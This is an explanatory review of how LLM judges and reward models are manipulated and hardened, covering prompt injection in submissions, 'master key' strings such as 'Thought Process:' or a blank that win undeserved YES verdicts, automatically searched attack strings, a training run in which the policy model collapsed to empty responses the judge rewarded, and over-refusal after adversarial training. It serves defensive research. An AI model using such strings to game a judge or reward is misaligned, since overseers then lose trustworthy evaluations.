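# Adversarial fine-tuning and self-critique prompting as defences for LLM judges

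## How LLM judges are manipulated and what it means to harden them

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores, compares or accepts work from another model, a person or a software tool. Developers turned to such judges because expert graders are slow and expensive, while automatic metrics such as BLEU are crude and mostly count the words that a text shares with a reference answer. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the LLM judge as an attempt to combine the scale of automatic metrics with the context-sensitive reasoning of experts.

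An LLM judge has to read whatever it grades, so whoever wrote the item can include text that changes the verdict without improving the work. Defenders can build safeguards around the judge or try to make the judge itself harder to fool, by training it on attacks or instructing it to look for them. How well a hardened judge works without safeguards matters in practice because safeguards cost money and add delay, and for some kinds of work, such as essays, no test can establish whether the work is good.

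### What a judge receives and returns

Gu and colleagues write the basic operation as

$$\mathcal{E} \leftarrow P_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$$

where $x$ is the item, $C$ is the context (instructions, criteria, perhaps some worked examples), $\oplus$ joins them into one input, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the verdict. The joining is where the weakness comes in. The model receives its instructions and the item as a single stream of text, and only its training leads it to treat one part as orders and the other part as evidence.

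The verdict takes several forms. A scoring judge returns a number, often from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. A pairwise judge picks the better of two candidates and can sometimes declare a tie. An accept-or-reject judge answers a yes/no question, such as whether an article supports a given sentence. For software engineering, *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) adds an optional reference solution to the judge's inputs, and an optional explanation and suggestions for improvement to its outputs.

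The most familiar use of LLM judges is in benchmarks. In one early study that He and colleagues review, GPT-4's verdicts on open-ended questions matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other. Another large use is judging code. He and colleagues found 42 studies of LLM judges in software engineering by August 2025, of which 27 dealt with generated code and five with patches, which are small changes that a developer or program proposes to existing code. Some of these judges predict whether a patch would pass tests without running them. Gu and colleagues also mention academic peer review, where LLM judges might help handle a sharp rise in submissions.

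The stakes are probably highest when an LLM judge supplies the reward for training another model. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes the standard arrangement. The model in training answers a question $q$ with a response $o$, and the judge, acting as a reward model, compares $o$ with a reference answer $a^*$. A YES becomes a reward of 1 and a NO becomes 0. A wrong verdict on a benchmark distorts a ranking, which someone can later correct, but a wrong reward changes the weights of the model in training and makes the rewarded behaviour more common in the next round.

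### Where manipulation comes from

Manipulation is content in the judged item that changes the verdict without changing the quality being judged. This definition excludes many faults that don't depend on the item's content, such as the tendency of some pairwise judges to favour whichever candidate comes first. Padding does count, because it can exploit a judge that prefers longer answers regardless of merit.

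The most obvious source of manipulation is an outside author who plants text in a submission. Someone submitting a paper, a patch or a competition entry has a reason to want a good verdict and controls every word the submission contains. In a prompt injection, the author writes text that the judge follows as an instruction. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a review of 45 security studies by Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), includes a 2024 prompt injection attack that makes a judge select whichever response the attacker has chosen. If the operator publishes the defence or allows repeated submissions, the author can design the next attempt around the defence, becoming an adaptive attacker.

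Judges can also be manipulated without an attacker. A model in training tends to drift towards whatever the judge rewards, even if that is an empty response. Zhao and colleagues came across this problem when one of their training runs collapsed. The model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (word fragments), mostly stock phrases that announced a solution without giving one, and the judge, a 72-billion-parameter model, kept marking them correct.

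The strings that matter in training look different from those of a deliberate attack. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, measure the difference by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is to a language model. Attack strings that researchers optimise mathematically against a model are often gibberish, with perplexities between a million and a hundred million, and a model in training would never produce them by chance. The strings that Li and colleagues studied have perplexities between 1 and 100, so a model could produce them in ordinary writing, and a filter for strange text would catch few of them.

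The hardest influences on a judge to identify are features that look harmless, such as a confident tone, a misleading comment above a function, or an oddly chosen variable name. He and colleagues single out code changes that mislead the judge without altering what the code does, because these resemble legitimate programming habits and so escape automatic detection. Whether such a feature counts as manipulation depends on what the judge is asked to assess. A judge assessing readability is right to mark code down for confusing variable names, but those names are irrelevant to whether the code works and should not change a verdict on that question.

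These sources overlap, since a model in training may happen on the same confident tone that an outside author chooses deliberately. But they search for weaknesses in different ways, so it matters which source a given test represents. A judge that withstands a fixed list of planted texts may still fail against a training process that makes thousands of attempts and keeps whatever works.

### Inside the judge or around it

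Intrinsic hardening means changing the judge's own weights or instructions so that it resists manipulation. Adversarial fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on attack examples paired with the correct verdict. Self-critique prompting changes the instructions to tell the judge to examine its own verdict for error, bias or manipulation before finalising it.

An external defence works outside the judge, leaving its weights and instructions unchanged. An input filter strips or blocks suspicious text before it reaches the judge. A separate detector, which may itself be a language model, classifies the item as manipulated or clean. Running the code is also an external defence. Unlike the other two, it provides evidence that the author's wording cannot alter, since a misleading comment doesn't affect whether a program passes its tests.

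Purifying code can be an external defence or a form of intrinsic hardening, depending on how the purified code is used. Purified code is adversarially altered code that a person or a program has rewritten into natural form with the same behaviour. A purifier that cleans each submission before it reaches the judge is an external defence. If developers instead use the purified versions as training data, as in the EP-Shield experiment with pairs of adversarial and purified code, the result is intrinsic hardening.

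Li and colleagues conclude that cleaning the input and hardening the model address different weaknesses. They found that filtering out suspicious strings almost eliminated manipulation of one judge but barely reduced it for another, which ordinary words could fool just as well.

### The training methods

Most hardening experiments rest on supervised fine-tuning, in which developers show the model an input together with the right output and adjust its weights to make that output more probable. For a yes/no judge, Zhao and colleagues write the quantity to minimise as

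$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum \log P_\theta(y \mid q, o, a^*)$$

where $y$ is the correct verdict and $\theta$ stands for the judge's weights. The loss is large when the judge gives the correct verdict a low probability. To harden a judge in this way, developers add manipulated responses to the training set with the label NO.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the computing resources such training needs. It freezes the original weights and, for each chosen layer, trains two small matrices whose product adjusts the layer's output.

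Preference training methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) use pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. DPO raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one. For a judge, the worse answer could be the verdict an attacker wants.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a form of reinforcement learning that, in this field, usually trains the model being judged, with the judge supplying the reward. The model writes several answers to the same question, the judge grades each one, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. This also tests the judge, because training reinforces any answer that earns an undeserved YES, so the model can learn to exploit the judge's errors without anyone writing an attack.

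There is also a difference between training on attacks once and training against an opponent who keeps attacking. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, give the classical form of the latter:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in T(x)} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) \right]$$

The inner part searches for the change $\delta$ to the input $x$ that does the most damage to the current model $f_\theta$, within some permitted set $T(x)$. The outer part then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the right output $y$ despite that change. The search is repeated as the model changes, so the model doesn't train only on attacks found against earlier versions. Repeating the search takes a lot of compute, and many developers instead collect attacks once and fine-tune on the collection. Xhonneux and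 colleagues treat this as a separate approach because it never adapts the model to the worst attack available at the time.

### Why a judge that rejects everything looks robust

Two rates, taken together, show whether hardening has worked. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad items that the judge accepts under attack, counting only those it rejects without an attack. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good items that the judge accepts.

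Suppose a test set holds 100 good answers and 100 bad ones. The original judge accepts 90 of the good answers and correctly rejects 80 of the bad ones. The testers then add an attack to those 80, and the judge accepts 40 of them, which gives an FPR of 40/80, or 50%. The calculation excludes the 20 bad answers the judge accepted before the attack. Li and colleagues use this method, which separates the effect of manipulation from ordinary error.

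| Judge (invented figures) | Bad answers rejected without attack | Of those, accepted under attack | FPR | Good answers accepted | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 40 | 50% | 90 of 100 | 90% |
| Hardened | 80 | 4 | 5% | 88 of 100 | 88% |
| Rejects everything | 100 | 0 | 0% | 0 of 100 | 0% |

The judge in the last row has the lowest FPR of the three because it never accepts an answer, even under attack. It is also useless, because it rejects correct answers too, and only the TPR measures that.

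Nobody would deploy a judge that always says NO, but training on attacks pushes a judge in that direction. Every attack example is labelled NO, so a model can fit them either by learning to recognise manipulation or by saying NO more often. A judge that has become somewhat stricter about everything is easy to mistake for a robust one. Zhao and colleagues raised this worry about their own method and checked how well the hardened judge agreed with human graders.

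A similar problem had already appeared in chat models. Xhonneux and colleagues showed that R2D2, an earlier method for training these models to resist attacks, produced a model that often refused harmless requests. Previous evaluations had missed this because they tested safety with the model's usual chat formatting on and usefulness with it off. The corresponding precaution for judges is to measure TPR on the kind of input they will receive in use.

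FPR figures from different experiments are not always comparable. Some describe a single attack, while in others an item counts as flipped if any attack in a set flips it. If ten attacks each flip a different 5% of the items, each attack has an FPR of 5%, but the set has an FPR of 50%. For judges that return scores, the rates can't be calculated without a cut-off. Li and colleagues tested one such judge and counted 4 or more out of 5 as acceptance. FPR also does not measure attacks meant to make a good item fail.

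### The 2025 proposal to harden judges of code

*From Code to Courtroom* (October 2025 version), a research roadmap for what LLM judges of software should be able to do by 2030, clearly states the idea of relying more on the judge and less on the defences around it. It argues that research on attacks has concentrated on overt methods such as prompt injection, which fairly simple input cleaning can often stop, and that subtler changes to code are more dangerous because a filter has nothing obvious to remove.

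They propose two kinds of defence. The first is external, such as detecting anomalies and cleaning training data that an attacker may have poisoned. The second is intrinsic, which they call "a more powerful approach" because it would reduce the reliance on external defences. Developers would fine-tune judges on collections of successful attacks, or on pairs of adversarial and purified code. Pairs are useful because both versions of a program behave identically, so a judge of correctness should give them the same verdict and has to learn to ignore the differences between them.

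For the prompt, He and colleagues suggest a chain of thought for security, in which the judge writes out a step-by-step analysis of possible threats before it decides. They also suggest self-correction cycles, in which the judge criticises its own verdict for signs of adversarial influence and revises it if necessary. In the first version, from March 2025, they had asked only for adversarial training and anomaly detection, with no mention of code pairs or self-correction. He, Shi and colleagues (2026) have since published the roadmap in the journal *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology* as *LLM-as-a-Judge for software engineering*.

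He and colleagues end the proposal by calling for internal and external defences together, and they don't estimate how much hardening the judge could reduce reliance on the external ones. One of the larger gains they report elsewhere in the roadmap came from giving the judge an external tool for running code, which raised its agreement with the truth from below 42% to about 72% in an experiment on telling correct Python solutions from incorrect ones. The experiment involved no attacks, so it isn't direct evidence about manipulation, but it does suggest that a judge can miss a lot when it only reads.

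He et al. recommend training on successful attacks, but the evidence for this is weaker than their wording implies. None of the three works they cite for the recommendation is about LLM judges.

In *Curiosity-Driven and Victim-Aware Adversarial Policies*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) train an opponent to beat game-playing agents that learned by reinforcement learning. The opponent makes legal but unusual moves that lead the agent into situations it handles badly. Their contribution is a stronger attack, which wins 7.3% more often on average than the best earlier method. The defence they test hides the opponent's position and behaviour from the agent, which is closer to an input filter than to training on attacks.

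Xhonneux and colleagues successfully trained chat models on attacks so that they would refuse harmful requests. They reduced the computation needed to find attacks by altering the numerical representation of the words instead of the words themselves. Training took 299 times less computation than R2D2, and the resulting models also resisted attacks in ordinary text, although the main tests used only 40 harmful requests. It is less clear whether this approach would work for judges, because the training data paired every harmful request with the same safe reply, a short refusal, and a judge has no such reply. If someone attaches an attack to a good answer, the judge should still accept the answer, so it has to ignore the attack and assess the answer itself.

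The remaining citation, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022), is closer to a warning. It compared two ways of finding inputs that make image classifiers fail, on four datasets and nine models. One method follows the gradient, the direction in which small pixel changes hurt the model most. The other alters images to activate parts of the network that earlier tests left idle. Retraining on the failures found by either method did not repair those found by the other. An earlier study had blamed the difference in how the methods changed images, since the second could also rotate and blur them. Yang and colleagues removed those options, and gradient-based training still did not repair the failures the second method found.

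The result shows why testing a judge on the attacks used in its training proves little. An informative test uses an attack that the developers kept out of training, preferably one found by a different method. Image classifiers are very different from language models, however, so the result does not show that a hardened judge would fail in the same way.

The roadmap offered a direction for research, but its citations do not establish that training on attacks makes a judge robust. Some evidence about judges existed by October 2025, though He and colleagues do not cite it. Three months earlier, Zhao and colleagues had built a training set to counter the failure that ruined their training run.

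## Master-RM: training on responses that contain no answer

In the training run that collapsed, Zhao and colleagues used 30,000 questions to improve the reasoning of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. They then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions. It answered 94% of them with only the words "Thought Process:" and most of the others with a single sentence promising to solve the problem step by step. The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct.

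The judge always had the reference answer, and recognising that the response didn't match it required no mathematical knowledge. The difficulty of the questions is therefore unlikely to explain the mistake.

### How often judges accept an empty response

To find out how common the weakness was, Zhao and colleagues collected ten strings they call master keys. Some are blanks or single punctuation marks, and others are phrases that usually open a solution, such as "Solution" and its equivalents in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They used each string as the entire response to about 18,000 questions from five test sets, two on general reasoning and three on mathematics, ranging from school word problems to competition problems.

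None of the strings answers any of the questions, so every YES is a mistake. There is also no unattacked response to compare with, so the FPR is the share of questions on which the judge outputs YES.

| Judge | Average FPR | Highest FPR for one string on one test set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
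| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse. For a judge that supplies rewards, the right-hand column probably matters more than the average, because the model being trained needs only one string that works. OpenAI's o1 had the lowest average in the table, yet one string fooled it on more than a third of the questions in one set.

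### Larger judges are not reliably safer

Zhao and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The false positive rate was lowest for the smallest model, rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, dropped at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

The smallest model is useless as a judge, even though its low FPR makes it look robust. Its agreement with human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The models with 1.5 billion or more parameters all scored between 0.80 and 0.88.

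Zhao and colleagues suggest that the smallest model compares text literally and answers NO whenever there is a difference, while slightly larger models detect vague similarities and answer YES too often. They suspect that the largest models tend to solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response they were supposed to grade. Al Masoud and colleagues present this last explanation as the root cause of the weakness, but the evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. Zhao and colleagues call it a hypothesis. They had noticed the behaviour occasionally in Claude 4 and rarely in other models, and their main evidence is that removing the question from the prompt sharply lowered the FPR.

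The FPR also depends heavily on the test. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried 13 kinds of manipulation, including empty symbols, on 471 mathematics problems. These manipulations fooled Qwen2.5-72B only 1.2% of the time on average, compared with the 66.8% that Zhao and colleagues found for the same model. The two teams used different prompts and mostly different strings, so a developer who changes the prompt can't assume that the old FPR still holds.

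### The training recipe

The remedy starts from 160,000 ordinary judging examples that Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) had already produced as a by-product of reinforcement learning in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*. During training, they had Qwen2.5-7B write four responses to each of 40,000 questions in mathematics and other school and university subjects, and kept the YES or NO that Qwen2.5-72B gave each response.

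Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 adversarial examples to this set. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, solve a random sample of the questions step by step, then kept only the first sentence of each solution and labelled it NO. For a question about an insurance premium, that sentence says that the first step is to identify the insured amount. It reads like the start of a competent solution but gives no answer.

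Nobody has to grade the new examples, because a response's first sentence almost never contains the final answer, so NO is nearly always the correct label. A few labels may be wrong for very easy questions, where a model can give the answer straight away.

*CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a judge to use a third label, "invalid", for responses that break off, repeat themselves or refuse to answer. This lets developers tell a missing answer from a wrong one, which is useful in a benchmark. The distinction matters less when the judge's verdict is used as a reward, since neither kind of response should be rewarded.

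Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the combined 180,000 examples to produce Master-RM-7B and Master-RM-32B, where RM stands for reward model. They trained each model on the data once, in batches of 128, for about 1,400 weight updates.

The loss is the one already given for a yes/no judge. Writing the two parts of the training set separately makes the effect of the new examples easier to see:

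$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(q,\,o,\,a^*,\,y)\,\in\, D} \log P_\theta(y \mid q, o, a^*) \;-\; \sum_{(q,\,o_1,\,a^*)\,\in\, A} \log P_\theta(\text{NO} \mid q, o_1, a^*)$$

The first sum covers the ordinary set $D$, where the recorded verdict $y$ may be YES or NO. The second covers the adversarial set $A$, where the response $o_1$ is the first sentence of a solution and the correct verdict is always NO. An adversarial example adds about 0.1 to the loss if the judge gives NO a probability of 0.9, but 2.3 if that probability is only 0.1, and training then changes the weights much more.

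The ordinary examples keep the judge from outputting NO for everything, because they outnumber the adversarial ones eight to one and include correct responses that it has to accept.

### Robustness and accuracy

The average false positive rate on the ten master keys was 0.1% for Master-RM-7B and 0.8% for Master-RM-32B. The most informative comparison is with Multi-sub RM, the judge that Su and colleagues trained on the 160,000 ordinary examples alone. Like Master-RM-7B, it started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

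| Judge | Average FPR | Highest FPR | Agreement with human graders (kappa) | VerifyBench accuracy | VerifyBench-Hard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 | 89.1% | 80.2% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 | 95.0% | 82.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 | 94.5% | 84.4% |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.87 | 95.2% | 86.8% |

Li and colleagues later repeated the test on four of the five question sets and confirmed the result for the 7B model. Even when they counted a question as a failure if any of the ten strings fooled the judge, Master-RM failed on at most 0.02% of the questions in any set, and Multi-sub RM failed on at most 0.63%.

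The last three columns show whether the judge lost accuracy. For the human comparison, five of the researchers independently graded 500 responses, using search engines but no language models, and their majority verdict was the standard. Master-RM-7B agreed with it as closely as GPT-4o did. *VerifyBench* (2025), by Yan, Jiang and colleagues, is a public benchmark that tests whether a judge can compare responses with reference answers, with a separate set of harder cases. Master-RM-7B scored half a point below Multi-sub RM on the ordinary set and nearly two points above it on the hard set.

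These results rule out the possibility that Master-RM had merely learned to say NO, since a judge that rejected everything would have a kappa of zero. A smaller drop in the TPR is still possible, because neither kappa nor overall accuracy isolates it, and a judge could reject a few more correct answers while catching more wrong ones. But there is no sign that training on the adversarial examples made the judge much worse.

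### How much ordinary judge training contributed

Most of the drop in average FPR came with ordinary judge training, without adversarial examples. The rate was 12.6% for the untrained 7B model, 1.1% after ordinary training and 0.1% with the 20,000 adversarial examples added, so ordinary training accounts for about 11.5 of the 12.5 percentage points. Some of that 11.5-point drop may be due to a change of prompt, because the specialised judges used their own template while the untrained model received a general one.

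The extra examples still cut the remaining errors by about 90%. Nearly all of those errors were in one test set, NaturalReasoning, whose questions span many subjects and often have long reference answers. Multi-sub RM had an average FPR of 5.2% there, compared with 0.7% for Master-RM-7B. On the other four sets, Multi-sub RM's FPR was already 0.1% or below.

Whether the last percentage point matters depends on the training task. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews a controlled experiment on arithmetic in which a model learned to exploit a flaw that reliably earned a reward, but ignored one that worked only half the time. Honest answers earned more reward than the unreliable flaw because the model could get most of the problems right. On very hard questions, a blank response could earn more than an honest attempt if it succeeds 11.5% of the time, as it did with Multi-sub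 RM on NaturalReasoning.

The large benefit of ordinary training is surprising because the labels came from Qwen2.5-72B, the same judge that had rewarded "Thought Process:" in the collapsed run. The trained judge was nevertheless far harder to fool than Qwen2.5-72B. One likely reason is that the responses Qwen2.5-72B labelled were still attempts to answer, which it mostly judged correctly. Su and colleagues showed the judge only the last line of each response, and they also suggest that the uneven quality and formatting of responses written during training may make a judge more robust. Many of those last lines presumably contained no usable answer, so the ordinary set would already have included examples similar to the adversarial ones.

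Training a judge for accuracy does not always make it robust. Zhao and colleagues tested two other specialised judges, General-Verifier and Omni-Judge, and found average FPRs of 9.7% and 14.3%. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their own 1.5-billion-parameter judge, which improved its accuracy but raised the rate at which misleading opening phrases fooled it from 21.7% to 35%. When they used this judge to supply rewards, the model being trained learned to exploit it with single symbols and gibberish.

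The form of the verdict may explain why the three judges did badly. They write out reasoning or a report as part of their output, whereas Multi-sub RM and Master-RM return only YES or NO. So does xVerify, another trained judge, which Huang and colleagues found very hard to fool. They argue that reasoning written before the verdict gives a misleading phrase more chances to influence the judge. But this can't be the full explanation, because the untrained Qwen2.5-72B also answered only YES or NO and failed badly. The judges also differ in their training data and starting models, so nobody has yet isolated the cause.

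The comparison between Multi-sub RM and Master-RM-7B is close to a controlled experiment, but different teams trained the two models. No similar comparison exists at 32B, because nobody trained a judge of that size on the ordinary examples alone. On NaturalReasoning, Master-RM-32B did worse than Multi-sub RM on five of the ten strings, including the Chinese, Japanese and Spanish words. Without a 32B control, it is impossible to tell whether the adversarial examples helped less at that size or the larger model started out worse.

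### What kind of generalisation the test measured

None of the ten master keys appeared in the training data, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the robustness extends beyond the attacks seen in training. This is true only in a limited sense, because the training examples were opening sentences without an answer, and several of the test strings were shorter, more generic versions of such sentences.

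Blanks and punctuation provide better evidence of generalisation, because they look nothing like a sentence from GPT-4o-mini. On NaturalReasoning, the FPR for a blank response fell from 11.5% with Multi-sub RM to 0.1% with Master-RM-7B, and the FPR for a colon fell from 11.0% to 2.9%. These improvements are about as large as those for English opening phrases. The model seems to have learned something broader than a list of phrases, perhaps that a response without an answer can't match the reference. The foreign-language words provide little evidence for or against generalisation, because Multi-sub RM already rejected them almost every time.

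However, all ten strings leave the response empty of content. The test did not include prompt injections or wrong solutions with a persuasive phrase attached, so a judge could reject every empty response and still be vulnerable to both.

Zhao and colleagues could have made the test harder with material they already had. They searched a collection of 1.5 million short texts for phrases similar in meaning to the English master keys, and the six they tried fooled GPT-4o on an average of 5% to 26% of questions, depending on the test set. They report results for these phrases only on GPT-4o. Li and colleagues tried strings from an automatic search, which fooled Master-RM nearly as often as they fooled Multi-sub RM, on up to about 10% of questions.

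There is also no training run with Master-RM as the judge. Gupta and Joshi point out that its near-zero FPR comes only from offline tests, in which the attacks are fixed in advance. Su and colleagues did use Multi-sub RM to supply rewards in training, and the resulting models' accuracy on questions from many subjects rose from 30.8% to 35.0% as the training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 questions. However, Qwen2.5-72B graded those results, so they are not an independent check against manipulation. No one has tested whether Master-RM would have prevented the collapse that led to its creation.

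## AdvJudge-Zero: training on automatically discovered attack strings

Zhao and colleagues chose their ten master keys by hand, after one of the keys had ruined a training run. Li and colleagues instead used AdvJudge-Zero, an automatic search that starts with no examples and finds short strings that turn a judge's NO into a YES. They trained three judges on these strings and tested them on held-out ones. They also used a hardened judge to supply the rewards, an experiment that is missing for Master-RM.

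The first version of the AdvJudge-Zero paper, from December 2025, reported that training cut the false positive rate of one judge, Omni-Judge, from 99% to 6% on competition mathematics, but the test strings came from the same collection as the training strings. The current version, published at NeurIPS 2026, adds tests on held-out strings, and against those the simplest form of the training did not help Omni-Judge on average.

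### The verdict as a gap between two scores

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, before it writes the next one. The higher the score, the more probable the token. For a judge that answers only YES or NO, two of these scores decide the verdict, and Li and colleagues define the logit gap as

$$F = z_{\text{No}} - z_{\text{Yes}}$$

NO is $e^F$ times as probable as YES, so the judge rejects the response when $F$ is positive and accepts it when $F$ is negative.

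Suppose a judge evaluating a wrong answer gives NO a score of 12.0 and YES a score of 10.5 (these numbers are invented). The gap of 1.5 makes NO about 4.5 times as probable as YES, so the judge rejects the answer. An attacker then inserts a short string that lowers the score for NO to 11.2 and raises the score for YES to 11.6. The gap is now −0.4, so the judge accepts the same wrong answer. The string moved the gap by 1.9, which would not have flipped the verdict if the gap had started at 5. This is why a string can work on one question and fail on another, and why a large set of strings flips more verdicts than any single one.

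This explanation holds only for judges whose first token is the verdict. In 1,000 checks on five ordinary models, the first token was always YES or NO. Under attack, whenever a YES appeared among the first ten tokens, it was also the first token. Judges that write out their reasoning before the verdict, such as General-Verifier, need a different explanation.

Both scores come from the same internal vector $h$, so the gap between them is roughly a linear function of it, $F \approx w \cdot h + b$, where $w$ is the direction that separates NO from YES. To flip a verdict, a string has to change $h$ by some $\Delta h$ with $w \cdot \Delta h < -F$. Li and colleagues measured these changes in three models and found that the changes point away from NO far more than random ones would. This result is nearly guaranteed because they looked only at successful flips, and they don't claim to have found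 a cause. More interestingly, 40–60% of the variation between the changes lay along a single direction, so different strings may push a judge in similar ways. This gives some reason to hope that training on a few strings will protect against others.

### Searching for ordinary-looking strings

The search first gives a model a question without its reference answer. The model proposes strings of up to seven tokens that are likely to open a solution, so they look ordinary. The search then puts each string into a complete judging prompt, computes $F$, and ranks the strings by how many verdicts they flip and how far they move the gap. One search takes 30 to 40 minutes on a single graphics processor.

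The strings it finds include punctuation, fragments of formatting, opening phrases of solutions, and parts of the markup that separates chat turns. The search used four datasets: AIME and MATH (competition mathematics), GSM8K (school word problems) and a mixed-subject set. On average, 37% of the strings found on one dataset also worked on at least one other, and 10% worked on all four.

Li and colleagues ran the search on six general-purpose models, for a total of 24 combinations of model and dataset. The FPR was above 90% in 22 of them. These figures count a question as a failure if any discovered string flips the verdict, but the average string still flipped about 38% of verdicts on its own. For Llama 3.3 70B on MATH, the best single string flipped 33% of verdicts, the best 70 together flipped 71%, and all 936 flipped 99.85%.

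The strings also worked on judges that the search had not targeted. Some strings from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model fooled LMUnit, a 70-billion-parameter judge that gives scores from 1 to 5. LMUnit gave 38% of bad responses a 4 or 5 without an attack and about 81% with the most effective strings.

Master-RM did much better, but its FPR on MATH was still 9.63%. None of the ten master keys had produced a false positive on that dataset. Some of this increase comes from giving the attack many more attempts. On a smaller set of 421 strings found on Llama and Gemma models, Master-RM's average FPR was only 1%. Master-RM is robust, but less so than the near-zero FPR on its own test strings suggested.

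### Replacing a response or adding to it

In these tests, as in the master-key experiments, the string is the whole response. Li and colleagues also tested responses that contain an answer to grade, by putting a wrong answer in a plausible sentence and adding one string at the end.

| Judge | MATH, string replaces response | MATH, string follows wrong answer | Four-dataset average, string follows wrong answer |
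|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 99.4% | 41.0% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.8% | 32.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 20.0% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 10.0% | 8.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.9% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9% | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Multi-sub RM | 10.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Master-RM-7B | 9.6% | 0% | 0% |

The two kinds of test used different sets of strings, and most of the figures for added strings come from only 50 questions per dataset, so small differences are unreliable. The overall drop is too large to be due to chance, and plausibly occurs because a visible wrong answer gives the judge something to compare with the reference.

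Which column matters depends on the source of the manipulation. A model in training can output only the string, so the first column describes a real danger for reward models. An outside author who wants a submission to pass will usually attach the string to a serious attempt, so there the first column greatly exaggerates the risk for most of these judges. The two judges built on Llama are the exceptions, and Omni-Judge still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

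### Building the training set

Li and colleagues chose three judges to harden: Omni-Judge, Multi-sub RM and the general-purpose model Qwen3-30B. For each, they built 10,000 training examples from about 1,320 questions and kept the other 95% of the datasets for testing.

Half of the examples have the label YES. Their responses consist of the reference answer, usually after a casual lead-in such as "So we get". The other half have the label NO and come in three roughly equal parts:

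- an attack string alone
- a wrong answer, borrowed from another question, after a similar lead-in
- an attack string, usually inside a sentence that would normally state the answer

Since right and wrong answers have similar lead-ins, the judge can't separate them by wording and has to compare the answer with the reference.

The training uses a LoRA adapter of rank 4, which restricts each layer's correction to four directions. One pass over the examples took 10 minutes for Multi-sub RM, 24 minutes for Omni-Judge and just over eight hours for Qwen3-30B.

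Li and colleagues created held-out attacks by dividing the strings by the family of model on which the search had found them. They trained Omni-Judge, which is based on Llama 3, on strings from Llama models and tested it on strings from Qwen and Gemma models. They trained the other two judges, both Qwen models, on Qwen strings and tested them on Llama and Gemma strings. Because the same search produced all the strings, the test doesn't show how well the judges would resist attacks found by a different method, the kind on which Yang and colleagues' image classifiers failed.

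The recipe also includes a rule for how often each string appears. Naive sampling gives every string the same chance. Class-balanced sampling first picks one of nine attack classes at random and then picks a string within it. The difference is large because the classes vary widely in size. Of the 265 strings in Omni-Judge's training pool, 130 are short fragments of text or formatting and 100 imitate chat markup in one particular way, while five classes contain only two strings each. A two-string class supplies about 25 of the roughly 3,300 attack examples under naive sampling and about 370 under class-balanced sampling.

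Li and colleagues defined the classes with simple rules after reading roughly 100 strings. Two language models given only short descriptions of the classes sorted the strings almost identically, so the boundaries are at least clear.

### Results on held-out strings

Naive sampling was enough for Qwen3-30B, whose FPR on held-out strings fell from 98.33% to 0.42%. Multi-sub RM already had a low FPR, which fell from 1.50% to 0.50% with naive sampling and to 0.58% with class-balanced sampling.

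Omni-Judge was the difficult case. Its FPR was 30.42% before training and 32.25% after naive training, a small difference that could be due to chance. Class-balanced sampling reduced it to 10.00%. Li and colleagues also tried three other ways of choosing the attack strings for this judge.

| Attack strings used to train Omni-Judge | FPR on Llama strings | FPR on held-out strings | Held-out, GSM8K only | Held-out, mixed subjects only |
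|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original judge) | 99.1% | 30.42% | 62.3% | 34.0% |
| Llama strings, naive | 0.0% | 32.25% | 40.3% | 71.7% |
| Llama strings, nine attack classes | 0.2% | 10.00% | 7.0% | 17.0% |
| Ten master keys | 0.5% | 15.00% | 12.0% | 36.0% |
| Llama strings, grouped by the verdicts they flip | 0.6% | 96.75% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Llama strings, grouped by wording | 0.8% | 99.58% | 100% | 99.3% |

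All five trained judges rejected almost all the Llama strings, but their FPRs on held-out strings ranged from 10% to nearly 100%. Testing only on the Llama strings therefore could not have distinguished the best judge from the worst. Naive training improved the judge on school word problems but made it twice as easy to fool on mixed subjects, a difference hidden by the average.

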